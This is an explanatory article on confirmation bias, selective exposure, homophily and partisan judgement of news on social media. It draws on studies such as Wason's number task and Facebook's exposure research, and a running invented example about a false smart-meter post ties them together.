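# Confirmation bias and social reinforcement in what social media users read, share, tag and flag

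## Confirmation bias and social reinforcement, and what users do with a post

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes. Social reinforcement occurs when other people strengthen a person's choice, through trust within a network, repeated exposure from several contacts, or approval such as likes. Psychologists have studied confirmation bias since the 1960s, mostly with people alone in a laboratory. On a social network such as Facebook or X, users choose what to read and pass on in front of friends, who react and whose choices determine much of what the users see next. This combination matters especially for false news, because platforms rely partly on users to report it, and the users who see a false story may be the ones most inclined to believe it.

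### One false post

In an invented example, a post's headline falsely claims that a power company's new electricity meters record conversations in the home. Below the headline is a photograph of an opened meter with a red circle around a small metal part. Anna, who has distrusted the company since a dispute over a bill, sees the post in her feed. So does her cousin Ben, an electrician who thinks well of the company and knows that the part is a clock crystal.

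Anna and Ben can each open the post or scroll past. The post is congenial to Anna, meaning that it agrees with her existing beliefs or loyalties, and uncongenial to Ben. If Anna opens congenial posts more often than uncongenial ones, she is practising selective exposure. Once she opens the post, she has to decide whether to believe it. Psychologists score such judgements over many items as discernment, which is how much more often a person believes (or shares) true items than false ones.

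Other people or the platform can see the next actions. Anna can share the post or tag it with a label, such as a hashtag about spying or a mark that the post is false. A flag is a kind of tag that reports a post to the platform as false or misleading. Ben might flag the post, or write a correction through Community Notes, a system that began on Twitter (now X) and that Meta has since adopted. The correction appears only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Ben can also ignore the post, which leaves no public trace.

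Researchers who work from platform data can see what users do but have to guess what they believe. Bessi, Caldarelli and colleagues (2014), in *Social determinants of content selection in the age of (mis)information*, treat a like as positive feedback and a share as a wish to make the post more visible. A comment can be positive or negative. These readings are reasonable, but Ben could share the post to mock it, and his share would look the same as Anna's in the data.

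### Confirmation bias

The standard demonstration of confirmation bias is a number task unrelated to news. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these fitted a simple rule he had in mind. The students wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and after each one he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

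Most students thought of a narrower rule and stuck with it. One 19-year-old tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5, and was told each time that her numbers fitted. She announced, wrongly, that each number was two more than the last. She then tried 2 6 10 and 1 50 99 and announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two, which was also wrong. Next she announced that the gaps between neighbouring numbers were equal, which was nearly the same idea in other words. She found the real rule after 17 minutes.

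Every triple that fit her rule, increasing by two, also fit Wason's, which required only that the numbers increase. The triple 8 10 12 would get a yes under either rule, so she could not learn from the answer which was right. She needed to try a triple that broke her own rule, such as 1 2 3, because a yes would have shown that her rule was wrong. Only six of the 29 students gave the correct rule at their first announcement. These six had tried eight triples on average, compared with fewer than four for those who started with a wrong rule, and they had much more often tried numbers that contradicted their own earlier reasons.

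Norman Wetherick objected in 1962 that a triple does not show what the student meant by it. Someone who writes 3 5 7 may be hoping to confirm "up by two", or may be trying to rule out "even numbers". Wason replied with further analyses and new experiments, in which some participants understood how to falsify a rule but many did not. Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998), now the usual reference on the subject, recounts this exchange. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Wason, though he wrote of "enumerative" thinking in his 1960 paper.

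Nickerson defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand. He says people usually do this unwittingly. Psychologists do not use the term for a defence lawyer who knowingly presents one side. Nickerson also distinguishes a motivated form, in which people protect a belief they care about, from an unmotivated form, which appears even when nothing is at stake, as with Wason's students, who had no reason to be attached to "up by two". Anna has a reason to want the story about the meters to be true, so both forms could affect her.

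Confirmation bias can affect how people search for evidence, interpret it and remember it. Wason's task shows biased search. Nickerson cites an experiment on interpretation by John Darley and Paget Gross (1983), in which two groups watched the same video of a child taking a school test. Viewers who believed that the child came from a well-off home rated her above her grade level, while those who believed she came from a poor one rated her below it. He also cites work by Deanna Kuhn in which participants remembered evidence as fitting their theories better than it had. The memory evidence is harder to interpret, since people may hold a view because they remember more reasons for it, rather than the other way round. Nickerson's short definition leaves out memory, but the definition used here includes it, as does *Confirmation bias*, a later glossary entry from FORRT, a network of researchers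 who promote open science.

Nickerson states the underlying mistake in terms of probability. How much an observation D supports a hypothesis H depends on the likelihood ratio,

$$\frac{p(D \mid H)}{p(D \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

that is, how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, relative to how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means no support either way. People often attend only to the top line. Anna looks at the photograph and reasons that a listening meter would contain a small metal part. It would. But an ordinary meter contains one too, so the ratio is about 1 and the photograph is worth nothing as evidence.

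Preferring agreeable sources may not always be a mistake. Brody and colleagues model a person who wants to know how current affairs will affect energy prices and chooses among newspapers with different slants to minimise the chance of settling on the wrong one of two hypotheses. An undecided reader does best with a neutral newspaper, and as the reader's confidence in one hypothesis grows, the best choice leans steadily further towards that hypothesis. The result depends on the mathematics of quantum probability, which lets the newspapers count as observations with no joint probability distribution. That seems a strong assumption, since a reader can buy two newspapers on the same day and compare them. Still, the model gives a reason not to infer irrationality from reading habits alone.

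### Seeking agreement and avoiding challenge

Biased search online has two parts, which older research tended to treat as one. Reinforcement seeking is the tendency to choose content that supports one's views, and challenge avoidance is the tendency to stay away from content that contradicts them. Garrett (2009), in *Echo chambers online?*, argued for separating the two because a news story often contains several viewpoints. They would always move together if getting more supporting information meant getting less opposing information, but a reader who picks a story for the views they share can get opposing views as well. Garrett's data, from 727 readers of two partisan news sites, showed a modest preference for agreement and only a marginal aversion to disagreement.

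Brugnoli, Cinelli and colleagues (2019), in *Recursive patterns in online echo chambers*, also separate reinforcement seeking from challenge avoidance, and note that challenge avoidance does more harm to democratic debate. The distinction also matters for flagging, because reinforcement seeking adds believers to a false post's audience, while challenge avoidance removes the people most likely to object. If Ben merely prefers posts he agrees with, he will still open the meter story now and then, see the clock crystal, and perhaps report the post. If he avoids posts that annoy him, he won't open the story and so won't find a reason to report it.

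### Three meanings of social reinforcement

Writers on social media use "social reinforcement" for at least three different things, often without saying which.

Bessi and colleagues define social reinforcement in terms of trust: people are more likely to trust information that comes from within their own network or that is somehow consistent with their beliefs. The second half of this definition is a problem because believing what fits one's beliefs is confirmation bias. Finding that social reinforcement, measured this broadly, accompanies confirmation bias therefore shows very little. It is better to keep only the first half of the definition. In that narrower sense, Anna gives the meter story more credit because her sister posted it, rather than a stranger.

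In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) uses "social reinforcement" to mean repeated exposure from several contacts. A simple contagion, such as a cold or a piece of gossip, usually needs only one contact to spread. In a complex contagion, a person needs exposure from several contacts before taking something up. Anna may dismiss the meter story when only her sister shares it, but take it seriously when two colleagues share it as well. Centola found this kind of pattern in people joining a health forum, but not everything that spreads among friends follows it.

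The last sense of social reinforcement is reward by approval. Anna shares the story, thirty people like it, and she becomes more willing to share the next one. Approval affects the person who posted, whereas trust and repeated exposure affect the reader. It also doesn't require a change in belief. Anna could come to doubt the meter story and keep posting others like it because her friends enjoy them.

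Social reinforcement can work against confirmation bias. Messing and Westwood found in *Selective Exposure in the Age of Social Media* that endorsements from other people outweighed the source's partisan label when readers chose news. If Anna's sister shares Ben's correction, Anna's trust in her network works against her bias. How often this happens depends on who is in the network.

### Homophily and echo chambers

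People tend to connect with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. Anna's friends are more likely than strangers to share her politics, her schooling and her opinion of the power company. Strong enough homophily may create an echo chamber, a cluster of like-minded users who mostly see content they agree with.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, a survey of the computational literature, that the field has no accepted definition of an echo chamber. Some studies look at who is connected to whom, others at what people see or think, and whether they conclude that echo chambers exist depends heavily on that choice. Estimates based on a demanding definition are small. A review from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, defines an echo chamber as an enclosed media space that can amplify messages and shield them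 from rebuttal, and cites estimates that 6 to 8 percent of the British public live in politically partisan ones for online news. That figure covers all the online news people read. Anna could read a balanced newspaper every morning and still have a Facebook feed in which nobody questions the meter story.

### Influence or similarity

Suppose Anna's friend Carla shares the meter story on Monday and Anna shares it on Tuesday. Carla may have influenced Anna, but they may also be friends because both distrust large companies, in which case Anna might have shared the story even if Carla hadn't.

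*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) introduces the problem with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might say yes because Joey inspires him, because they met through a shared taste for thrills, or because the bridge is collapsing and jumping is safer. Restraining Joey tends to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's example is the cause. Similarly, a platform that hides Carla's post does not know whether this will affect what Anna does.

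Their proof uses three quantities: a trait X that nobody recorded (distrust of large companies), a behaviour Y (sharing) and the friendship tie A. Carla's share on Monday is a clue to her X. Because similar people become friends, her X is a clue to Anna's X, which affects whether Anna shares on Tuesday. So Carla's Y predicts Anna's Y even if Anna never saw the post. Neither adjusting for Anna's earlier behaviour nor adding a third friend to the analysis removes the link. To isolate influence, a researcher has to measure the part of X that drives sharing or the part that drives friendship, or make strong assumptions about how the process works.

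*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds shared surroundings to similarity as a rival explanation. Anna and Carla may live on the same street and have received the same badly worded letter about their meters. On a social network, the platform is another possible explanation. Kozitsin and Proskurnikov (2026), in *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media*, studied likes among about 290,000 users of the Russian network VKontakte and found that activity among friends of friends predicted whether a user liked a post. But they could not see anyone's feed, so they could not rule out that the platform showed popular posts to more people.

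Ignoring homophily can lead to very large overestimates of influence. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, followed the spread of a mobile service among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. People with at least one friend on the service were about nine times as likely to join as random users, but about three times as likely as users who matched them on 46 recorded characteristics. Homophily accounted for more than half of the apparent contagion. The remainder is an upper limit on influence because, as Shalizi and Thomas point out, matching on recorded traits does not control for unrecorded ones.

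Researchers can measure influence better by assigning connections at random, as Centola did, so that neighbours in the network have no more in common than strangers, or by waiting for an outside shock. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, tracked 276,431 academics as some of them moved from Twitter/X to its rival Bluesky. In August 2024 a Brazilian court order cut off access to X in Brazil, which pushed many Brazilians to move for reasons unrelated to the tastes of their foreign contacts. The researchers could then check whether foreigners with more Brazilian ties followed. They also matched users day by day with similar users whose contacts had not yet moved. Naive comparisons overstated peer influence roughly tenfold. A contact's move still about doubled a user's chance of moving within a day, but the effect had mostly gone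 within a week. One contact was usually enough, so this was largely a simple contagion. Joining a service is not the same as passing on a rumour, so these exact ratios probably do not carry over to false posts, but naive comparisons very likely overstate peer influence there too.

Imitation can also be mistaken for confirmation bias, though this mistake gets less attention. Shalizi and Thomas show with a simulation that when people copy their friends, and friends are alike, a lasting trait can come to predict behaviour that it does not cause. If the meter story happens to start among people who distrust large companies, copying alone will keep it mostly among such people for a while. If a researcher then finds that distrustful users share it more often than others, confirmation bias and imitation explain the result equally well.

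## Choosing what to read

Before Anna or Ben can judge the meter story, a friend or an account they follow has to post it, the platform's ranking algorithm has to place it in their feed, and they have to open it. News that conflicts with a reader's views can drop out at any of these stages. The stage where most of it drops out matters, because a platform can change its ranking more easily than it can change people's friends or tastes.

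### Opposing news on Facebook

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) measured the loss at each stage using internal data from Facebook, which employed all three researchers. They studied 10.1 million American users who gave a political ideology in their profiles, over six months from July 2014. Software sorted shared links into hard news, such as politics and world affairs, and soft content, such as sport and travel. The researchers kept 226,000 hard news stories. Users could have seen these stories in friends' posts about 3.8 billion times. The stories appeared on screen 903 million times and drew 59 million clicks.

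The researchers decided which side a story belonged to by averaging the ideology of the people who shared it. A "conservative" story is therefore one that mostly conservatives shared, whatever its wording. A neutral report on a subject that mainly interests conservatives would count as conservative.

If users had received stories from random people on Facebook, opposing news would have made up about 45 percent of the hard news reaching liberals and about 40 percent of that reaching conservatives. It made up 24 and 35 percent, respectively, of the hard news their friends shared. Ranking then made opposing stories less likely to appear than congenial ones, by 8 percent for liberals and 5 percent for conservatives. When a story did appear, liberals were 6 percent less likely to click on it if it was opposing, and conservatives were 17 percent less likely.

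The ranking and clicking percentages are relative, so they change the overall mix less than they may seem to. If a conservative's friends share 35 opposing stories for every 65 congenial ones, ranking changes the ratio to about 33 to 65 (35 × 0.95), and clicking changes it to about 28 to 65 (35 × 0.95 × 0.83), so about 30 percent of the clicked stories are opposing. The last two rows below come from this calculation.

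| Opposing share of hard news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | about 23% | about 34% |
| Clicked | about 21% | about 30% |

Almost all of liberals' loss of exposure to opposing news comes from who their friends are, while for conservatives friends account for about five percentage points and clicks for about four. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that users' choices limited this exposure more than the algorithm did. Their figures support this for conservatives, but for liberals the algorithm's ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking. They also note that clicks are an imperfect measure of reading, since people can read a headline and summary without opening the story.

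### Disputes over the Facebook figures

Critics immediately questioned the sample. Christian Sandvig, in Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), pointed out that only 9 percent of Facebook users gave an ideology, and that the researchers could interpret only 46 percent of those answers. That left about 4 percent of users, who had chosen to state their politics and probably read political news differently from everyone else. Bakshy replied, in Quartz's *Facebook’s “proof” that it’s not a political echo chamber*, that his team had used everyone for whom it could answer the question.

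In a follow-up, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the Facebook researchers put their sample at 25 percent of active American adults on the site. The two percentages seem to have different denominators. If 10.1 million people were a quarter of active users, there were about 40 million active users, far fewer than the number of Americans with accounts. The researchers thought it plausible that people in their sample were more interested in politics and had a stronger political identity than most users. In a preliminary analysis, people with a weaker stated ideology had more opposing content at every stage. The original study therefore probably overstates how much opposing news an average user loses, though it may be a fair guide to people with strong opinions.

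Sandvig also thought it made no sense to ask which stage matters more, because users choose only from what the algorithm has already let through. Users' choices also affect the algorithm, which takes account of the websites they have clicked on before. If Ben scrolls past posts about the power company for a month, the algorithm may stop showing him such posts. A comparison of the stages would then attribute the missing posts to the algorithm, although Ben's own choices led it to remove them.

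The order of the feed causes a further problem because, as an essay in Noema stresses, click rates fell steeply from top to bottom. Bakshy and colleagues adjusted for position when they estimated users' preferences. This was reasonable, since not clicking on the fortieth item is weak evidence of a user's tastes. But their figure for ranking covers only whether a story appeared. If the algorithm tended to place opposing stories lower down, their analysis seems to attribute the lost clicks to neither the algorithm nor the user.

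The comparison is still meaningful despite Sandvig's objection. If ranking were neutral and everything else stayed the same, the mix would change by one or two percentage points. But this estimate covers only a single pass through the feed, so it leaves out how clicks alter the ranking and the ranking alters later clicks. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, conceded that his and his colleagues' conclusion had also ignored the systems that recommend new friends. Algorithms may therefore have contributed to the loss at the friend stage, which was the largest.

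### Experiments on selective exposure

Platform data cannot show what a user would have opened if their feed had contained different stories. Experiments can test this because the researcher controls which stories people can choose from.

Garrett, who found that readers are drawn to agreement more than they are put off by disagreement, recruited participants in early 2005 through AlterNet, a left-leaning news site, and WorldNetDaily, a right-leaning one. Each participant chose the most interesting of three issues (gay marriage, social security reform or civil liberties) and saw five current news items about it, each with a headline, a source and a two-line excerpt. Participants ticked the items they wanted to read, then rated how much they expected each item to support their position and how much they expected it to challenge it, on separate scales from 2 to 10. They then had 15 minutes to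 read.

Each extra point of expected support raised the odds that a participant ticked a story by about 28 percent. Each extra point of expected challenge lowered the odds by about 6 percent, though this effect was only marginally significant. Once people had opened a story, they spent about 9 percent longer on it for each point of challenge they found in it, and only about 2 percent longer for each point of support. Garrett had predicted this, reasoning that people look harder for flaws in what they disagree with. Ben would be a useful reader of the meter story because, if he opens it at all, he is likely to study the photograph.

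One weakness of the design is that participants rated the stories after ticking them, so someone who had passed over a story may have rated it as less supportive to justify that choice. Three-fifths of the participants also described themselves as strong partisans, about three times the national proportion. Garrett thought that more typical readers might not avoid challenging stories at all. He also warned that a preference for agreement alone could still produce one-sided reading if people had to choose between an outlet that nearly always supports their views and one that nearly always challenges them.

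Also in 2009, Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick and Jingbo Meng recorded reading time without asking people which articles they wanted. Software logged what participants read as they browsed an online magazine with articles on both sides of several political issues. Participants spent 36 percent more time on articles that matched their views. This is compatible with Garrett's result on reading time, because Garrett timed only stories that people had already opened, whereas total reading time also depends on how many articles of each kind people open.

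Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling validated versus being correct*, combined the results of studies that let people choose between congenial and uncongenial information. There were 91 of these, according to *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, a later paper on how people search for evidence before decisions. The average preference for congenial information was d = 0.36, meaning that the difference was 0.36 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as small to moderate. The later paper expresses this as 1.92 supporting pieces of information for every opposing one. The number matches the usual conversion of d into an odds ratio:

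$$e^{\pi d/\sqrt{3}} = e^{0.653} \approx 1.92$$

It is therefore safer to treat the figure as odds than as a count of what people read. Dolores Albarracín similarly told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side about one time in three.

Hart and colleagues attribute the variation between studies to two motives. People want to defend what they already think, and they want to be right. Albarracín's example of the second motive is a buyer who loves a house but still pays for an inspection. Defence should matter more when a belief is important to someone and feels insecure. As predicted, the preference for supporting information was stronger among closed-minded people and those strongly committed to their view. It was weaker when people felt confident in their view, and when something had supported it just before they chose what to read. People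 preferred opposing information when it was useful for something they were trying to do.

These conditions make it hard to predict what Anna will do. Her dispute over the bill has committed her to a low opinion of the company, which should make her avoid Ben's correction. But if she has to decide by Friday whether to let an engineer install a new meter, she has a reason to read it. The result on prior support suggests that agreement from friends could make Anna more willing to look at the other side, which is at odds with the usual picture of echo chambers. That effect may not carry over to a social network, where she may receive support every day rather than once, as in laboratory studies.

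### Endorsements and source labels

Garrett's participants could see who had published a story but not whether other people liked it, so Messing and Westwood added that information. In their main experiment, 739 people recruited online used a page resembling a social media feed and chose one of four stories in each of four news categories. The researchers assigned source labels at random, so a given headline could carry the logo of right-leaning Fox News, left-leaning MSNBC, USA Today or Reuters. Participants saw only these labels, only the number of people who had recommended each story on Facebook, or both. In every set of four, one story had more than 10,000 recommendations and the other three had no more than 1,000.

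With source labels alone, Republicans chose stories marked Fox News 38 percent of the time. When recommendations also appeared, they did so 25 percent of the time, the rate expected from random choice among four stories (d = 0.55). Democrats' choice of MSNBC fell only from 30 to 27 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a story from an opposing source had many recommendations, partisans who saw both cues picked it more than twice as often as expected by chance.

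The evidence that endorsements cancel partisan preference comes mainly from Republicans, who made up 17 percent of the sample. A second study, with 141 students and 80 real news stories, found that endorsements had a much smaller effect. The students opened 14.1 percent of endorsed stories and 12.9 percent of the others (d = 0.08). They showed no detectable preference for sources on their own side, so the study could not test whether endorsements cancel such a preference.

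A larger problem with applying the main experiment to a real feed is that the researchers assigned recommendations at random, so a high number was as likely to appear on an uncongenial story as on a congenial one. Anna's recommendations come from her friends. Friends in the Facebook study shared much less opposing news than random users would have, especially with liberals, so following friends' recommendations would usually lead a person towards congenial stories. The experiment shows that people will choose a story with a source label they dislike when many others recommend it, but not that their own friends will recommend such stories.

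Recommendation counts may also attract clicks more than they persuade. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) had 1,000 people rate 21 political headlines, each with a randomly chosen level of likes, shares and comments. The numbers had no significant effect on how accurate people thought a headline was or how willing they were to share it. Participants had to rate every headline, so the study could not show whether the numbers would have affected which ones they opened.

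### The user's choice and the algorithm's

Web search gives the clearest evidence that users' choices matter more than algorithms. During the American elections of 2018 and 2020, Ronald Robertson and colleagues (2023) recorded what Google Search showed volunteers and which links they followed. In both years, the news sources people chose were more partisan and less reliable than those in their search results. The researchers concluded that users' own choices were the main reason they read such sources.

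This result may not carry over to a feed. A person who searches Google for "smart meter clock crystal" has already chosen a topic. Anna didn't search for the meter story; her friends and the ranking algorithm put it in her feed. Platforms also differ. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) recounts earlier research that found stronger political segregation on Facebook than on Reddit, where even users with extreme views mixed with a more varied group of people. The two sites attract different users, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of design from the effect of who joins.

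In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) repeated the three-stage analysis on a much larger scale, with aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. They measured segregation on a scale from 0, where liberals and conservatives see the same sources, to 1, where they have none in common. Segregation was high in the news that users could have seen, higher in what the algorithm showed them, and highest in what they engaged with. This suggests that the algorithm's ranking and users' own choices both add to segregation.

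Messing disputed the part about ranking in a letter to *Science*, published with a reply as *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). He argued that the result depends on whether a source means a website or an individual web page. If Anna watches a YouTube video attacking smart meters and Ben watches one in which an engineer explains them, they count as visiting the same website but different web pages. Segregation rose after ranking when measured by website, but when measured by web page it was much higher from the start, and ranking made no meaningful difference to it overall.

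González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall figure combines opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in news posted by individual users and Facebook pages, and greatly reduced it in news from Facebook groups. They also pointed out that another measure, of how far audiences split into two distant camps, rose after ranking even in the analysis by web page. Messing seems to be right that web pages are the better unit, and on that basis the average effect of ranking on segregation was close to zero. But the small effect from 2015 seems to have persisted for friends' posts, so the average doesn't describe what happens to users who see mostly those.

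An experiment from the same election replaced the ranked feed with posts in order of time, newest first. Facebook's ranking gave people more posts of all kinds from like-minded sources than the time-ordered feed did, but less political content from them. Messing takes this as evidence against an algorithm that isolates people politically. González-Bailón and Lazer answer that an experiment on about 23,000 users, comparing two ways of ordering a feed, was not designed to measure segregation across the platform. The experiment does show that "no algorithm" is a poor baseline for political balance, since a feed in order of time gives most space to whoever posts most. (None of the experiments from this project found that changing people's feeds made them less polarised.)

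Changes to ranking algorithms provide another kind of evidence. The economist Callum Shaw used Facebook data from 2017 to 2019 to estimate how strongly sharing by one political group predicted what other groups saw. His measure of homophily in the network rose by 117 percent at the time of an algorithm update. The measure reflects who sees whose posts, so it can change while everyone keeps the same friends. Something else may have happened at the same time, but a sudden change in users' tastes would be hard to accept as the explanation for such a large increase. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, studied two changes to Facebook's ranking and found an effect from only one. When Facebook demoted posts that beg for likes and comments, recently founded news sites lost visitors from Facebook relative to Twitter. When it promoted posts from friends, they found no effect on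 visits to news sites.

People can also change what reaches them by following different accounts, but they seldom do so when asked. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) ran advertisements on X in February 2025, aimed at followers of five accounts that had spread false health stories. The advertisements suggested following either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, or a group of scientists who explain health research to the public. They were displayed 28,582 times, and about 1 percent of displays led to a click. The most successful version, which invited people to "break the bubble" by following the CDC, had a click rate of 1.56 percent. The researchers could count new followers only for the scientists' account, which gained three from 118 clicks. Few people click on any advertisement, so these results are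 weak evidence of how people would respond to a friend's suggestion. But they do suggest that showing a better source to people who follow unreliable ones is seldom enough to make them follow it.

Simulations can hold users' behaviour fixed and vary only the algorithm, which is impossible on a live platform. In Zhao, Sasahara and Chen's *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026), each of 500 simulated users holds an opinion between −1 and 1. A user ignores any post whose opinion is more than 0.45 away from its own, and moves towards the average of the remaining posts:

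$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \alpha\left(\bar{\tau}_i - x_i(t)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the user's opinion, $\bar{\tau}_i$ is the average opinion in the acceptable posts, and $\alpha$ is the strength of influence. Sometimes a user also unfollows an account it disagrees with and follows one whose recommended post it agrees with.

When the algorithm recommended posts from people with many contacts in common with the user, opinions typically split into camps before the network did. When it recommended posts with opinions close to the user's own, the network typically split first. Individual users also became isolated sooner, and the camps took longer to move apart but ended further apart. The users followed the same rules in both cases, so the algorithm caused the difference. However, the model assumes that users drop accounts they disagree with, so it shows how an algorithm could build on selective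 exposure but doesn't measure how much selective exposure there is.

If recommendations work like this, measuring people's opinions at one moment could miss the early damage. Ranking could also show little effect on a single day, as in the Facebook data, and still affect whom people follow a year later. No study of a real platform has yet followed the same users through all three stages long enough to check this.

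### Mixed news diets

Some researchers think selective exposure gets too much attention, because most people read news from more than one side. In *Americans don't live in partisan news echo chambers*, Garrett, Carnahan and Lynch (2013) reported from surveys that Americans were not abandoning mainstream news for partisan sites. People who used sources that shared their views were also more likely than others to use opposing sources. The researchers acknowledged that the answers were self-reported and that people may like to appear even-handed.

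The behavioural evidence mostly suggests that partisans read news from both sides. In the Facebook study, a fifth or more of the hard news that committed liberals and conservatives clicked on came from the other side. This is compatible with selective exposure, because someone who chooses items that fit their views two times in three still reads a mix of news while clearly favouring their own side.

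A list of the outlets people use can also hide how they choose among an outlet's articles. Messing gives the example of the *New York Times*, where conservatives may share the conservative columnists and liberals the liberal ones. Both groups would report reading the same newspaper. People may also open opposing stories without being open to the views in them. The political scientist Diana Mutz told the *New York Times*, in remarks that Sandvig quotes at the Social Media Collective, that people who care about politics read everything, sometimes to mock the other side or argue with it better. This may not matter much for catching false stories, since a hostile reader can report a post as well as a curious one can.

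For a single false post, what the average user reads matters less than who opens that post. Suppose that a quarter of the people whose friends share the meter story are sceptics like Ben. Using the larger of the two Facebook figures at each later stage, sceptics are 8 percent less likely to see the story and 17 percent less likely to click on it, so their share of the readers falls from 25 percent to about 20 percent. Ranking and clicking would therefore leave plenty of sceptics in the audience, and by Garrett's results they would read the story more closely than the believers. The share of sceptics at the start matters far more. If nearly all of Anna's friends distrust the company, or if the story circulates mainly among pages that only such people follow, as most of the stories that fact-checkers rated false did in 2020, hardly any sceptics may get the chance to open it.

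## Judging a claim by what one already believes

Anna and Ben have both opened the meter story and now have to decide whether to believe it. They can't check most of it, because neither has seen the meter in the photograph or knows who took the picture. But they can compare the claim with what they already know about meters and the company, consider who posted it, and look for reasons it might be wrong.

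People look harder for objections to claims they disagree with. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes*, review experiments in which participants simply accepted political arguments they agreed with but thought up objections to the others. In other experiments, participants rated research on capital punishment as more rigorous when its conclusion matched their own view. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro point out that it isn't always a mistake, since people may hold a view precisely because they have never found a good objection to it.

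### Sensitivity and threshold

A person can believe a false claim that fits their views because they are bad at telling true from false, or because they accept most claims that fit their views. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. The theory assumes that headlines vary in how plausible they seem to a reader, and that true headlines seem more plausible on average, though many false ones seem as plausible as true ones. The reader judges a headline true if it seems plausible enough.

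Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average plausibility of true and of false headlines. The threshold (c) is how plausible a headline has to seem before the reader accepts it. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H, which is the share of true headlines the reader calls true, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of false headlines the reader calls true:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

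The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. A negative c means the reader leans towards saying "true".

Suppose Anna judges 100 headlines that criticise the power company, which fit her existing views, and 100 that praise it. Half of each set are true.

| Headlines | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | d′ | c |
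|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 42 of 50 (84%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Uncongenial | 25 of 50 (50%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 1 | +0.5 |

Anna tells true from false equally well in both sets, and her discernment, measured as a simple difference in percentages, is 34 points in each. But she believes half of the congenial falsehoods and only about one in six of the uncongenial ones, a bias that a researcher who looked only at discernment would miss.

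### Evidence for a partisan threshold

Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, found this pattern in four experiments with 2,423 Americans. In the first, 373 Democrats and Republicans read 60 political headlines, half of them true, and half favouring each party. The headlines appeared without a source, so participants had only the claim itself to go on. About half the participants judged whether each headline was true. They were about equally good at this whichever party the headline favoured, but their threshold was much lower for headlines that favoured their own. (The rest said only whether they would share each headline, and its truth made almost no difference to their answers.)

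To see which mattered more, the researchers measured each person's sensitivity and partisan bias on half of the headlines and used these to predict which falsehoods the person would believe in the other half. Partisan bias was the better predictor. But this analysis left out how readily a person says "true" in general. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, included this tendency in a study of 274 Americans and found that it predicted belief in congenial falsehoods more strongly than partisan bias did. So some people probably believe the meter story because they believe most things they read, whatever they think of the company.

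A partisan threshold also leads people to reject true news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 papers covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news (d = 1.12), and whether the news suited their politics had no detectable effect on this difference. But they were too sceptical of uncongenial news, by 0.58 standard deviations. For congenial news, the estimate was 0.20 towards gullibility, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are not gullible about congenial news, but that seems a little too strong for such a close result. It is safer to say that unwarranted doubt about uncongenial news is the larger error. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* also makes this argument. Ben's doubt about the meter story could be a step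 towards flagging it, but the same habit could lead Anna to reject his accurate correction.

### Bias or lack of reflection

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in *Lazy, not biased* (2019) that people fall for false news mainly because they don't stop to think. They measured reflection with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

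Pennycook and Rand found that people who scored high on this test were less likely to believe false headlines, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. They had reasoned that if people use their intelligence to defend their side, high scorers should be especially likely to believe falsehoods that favor it.

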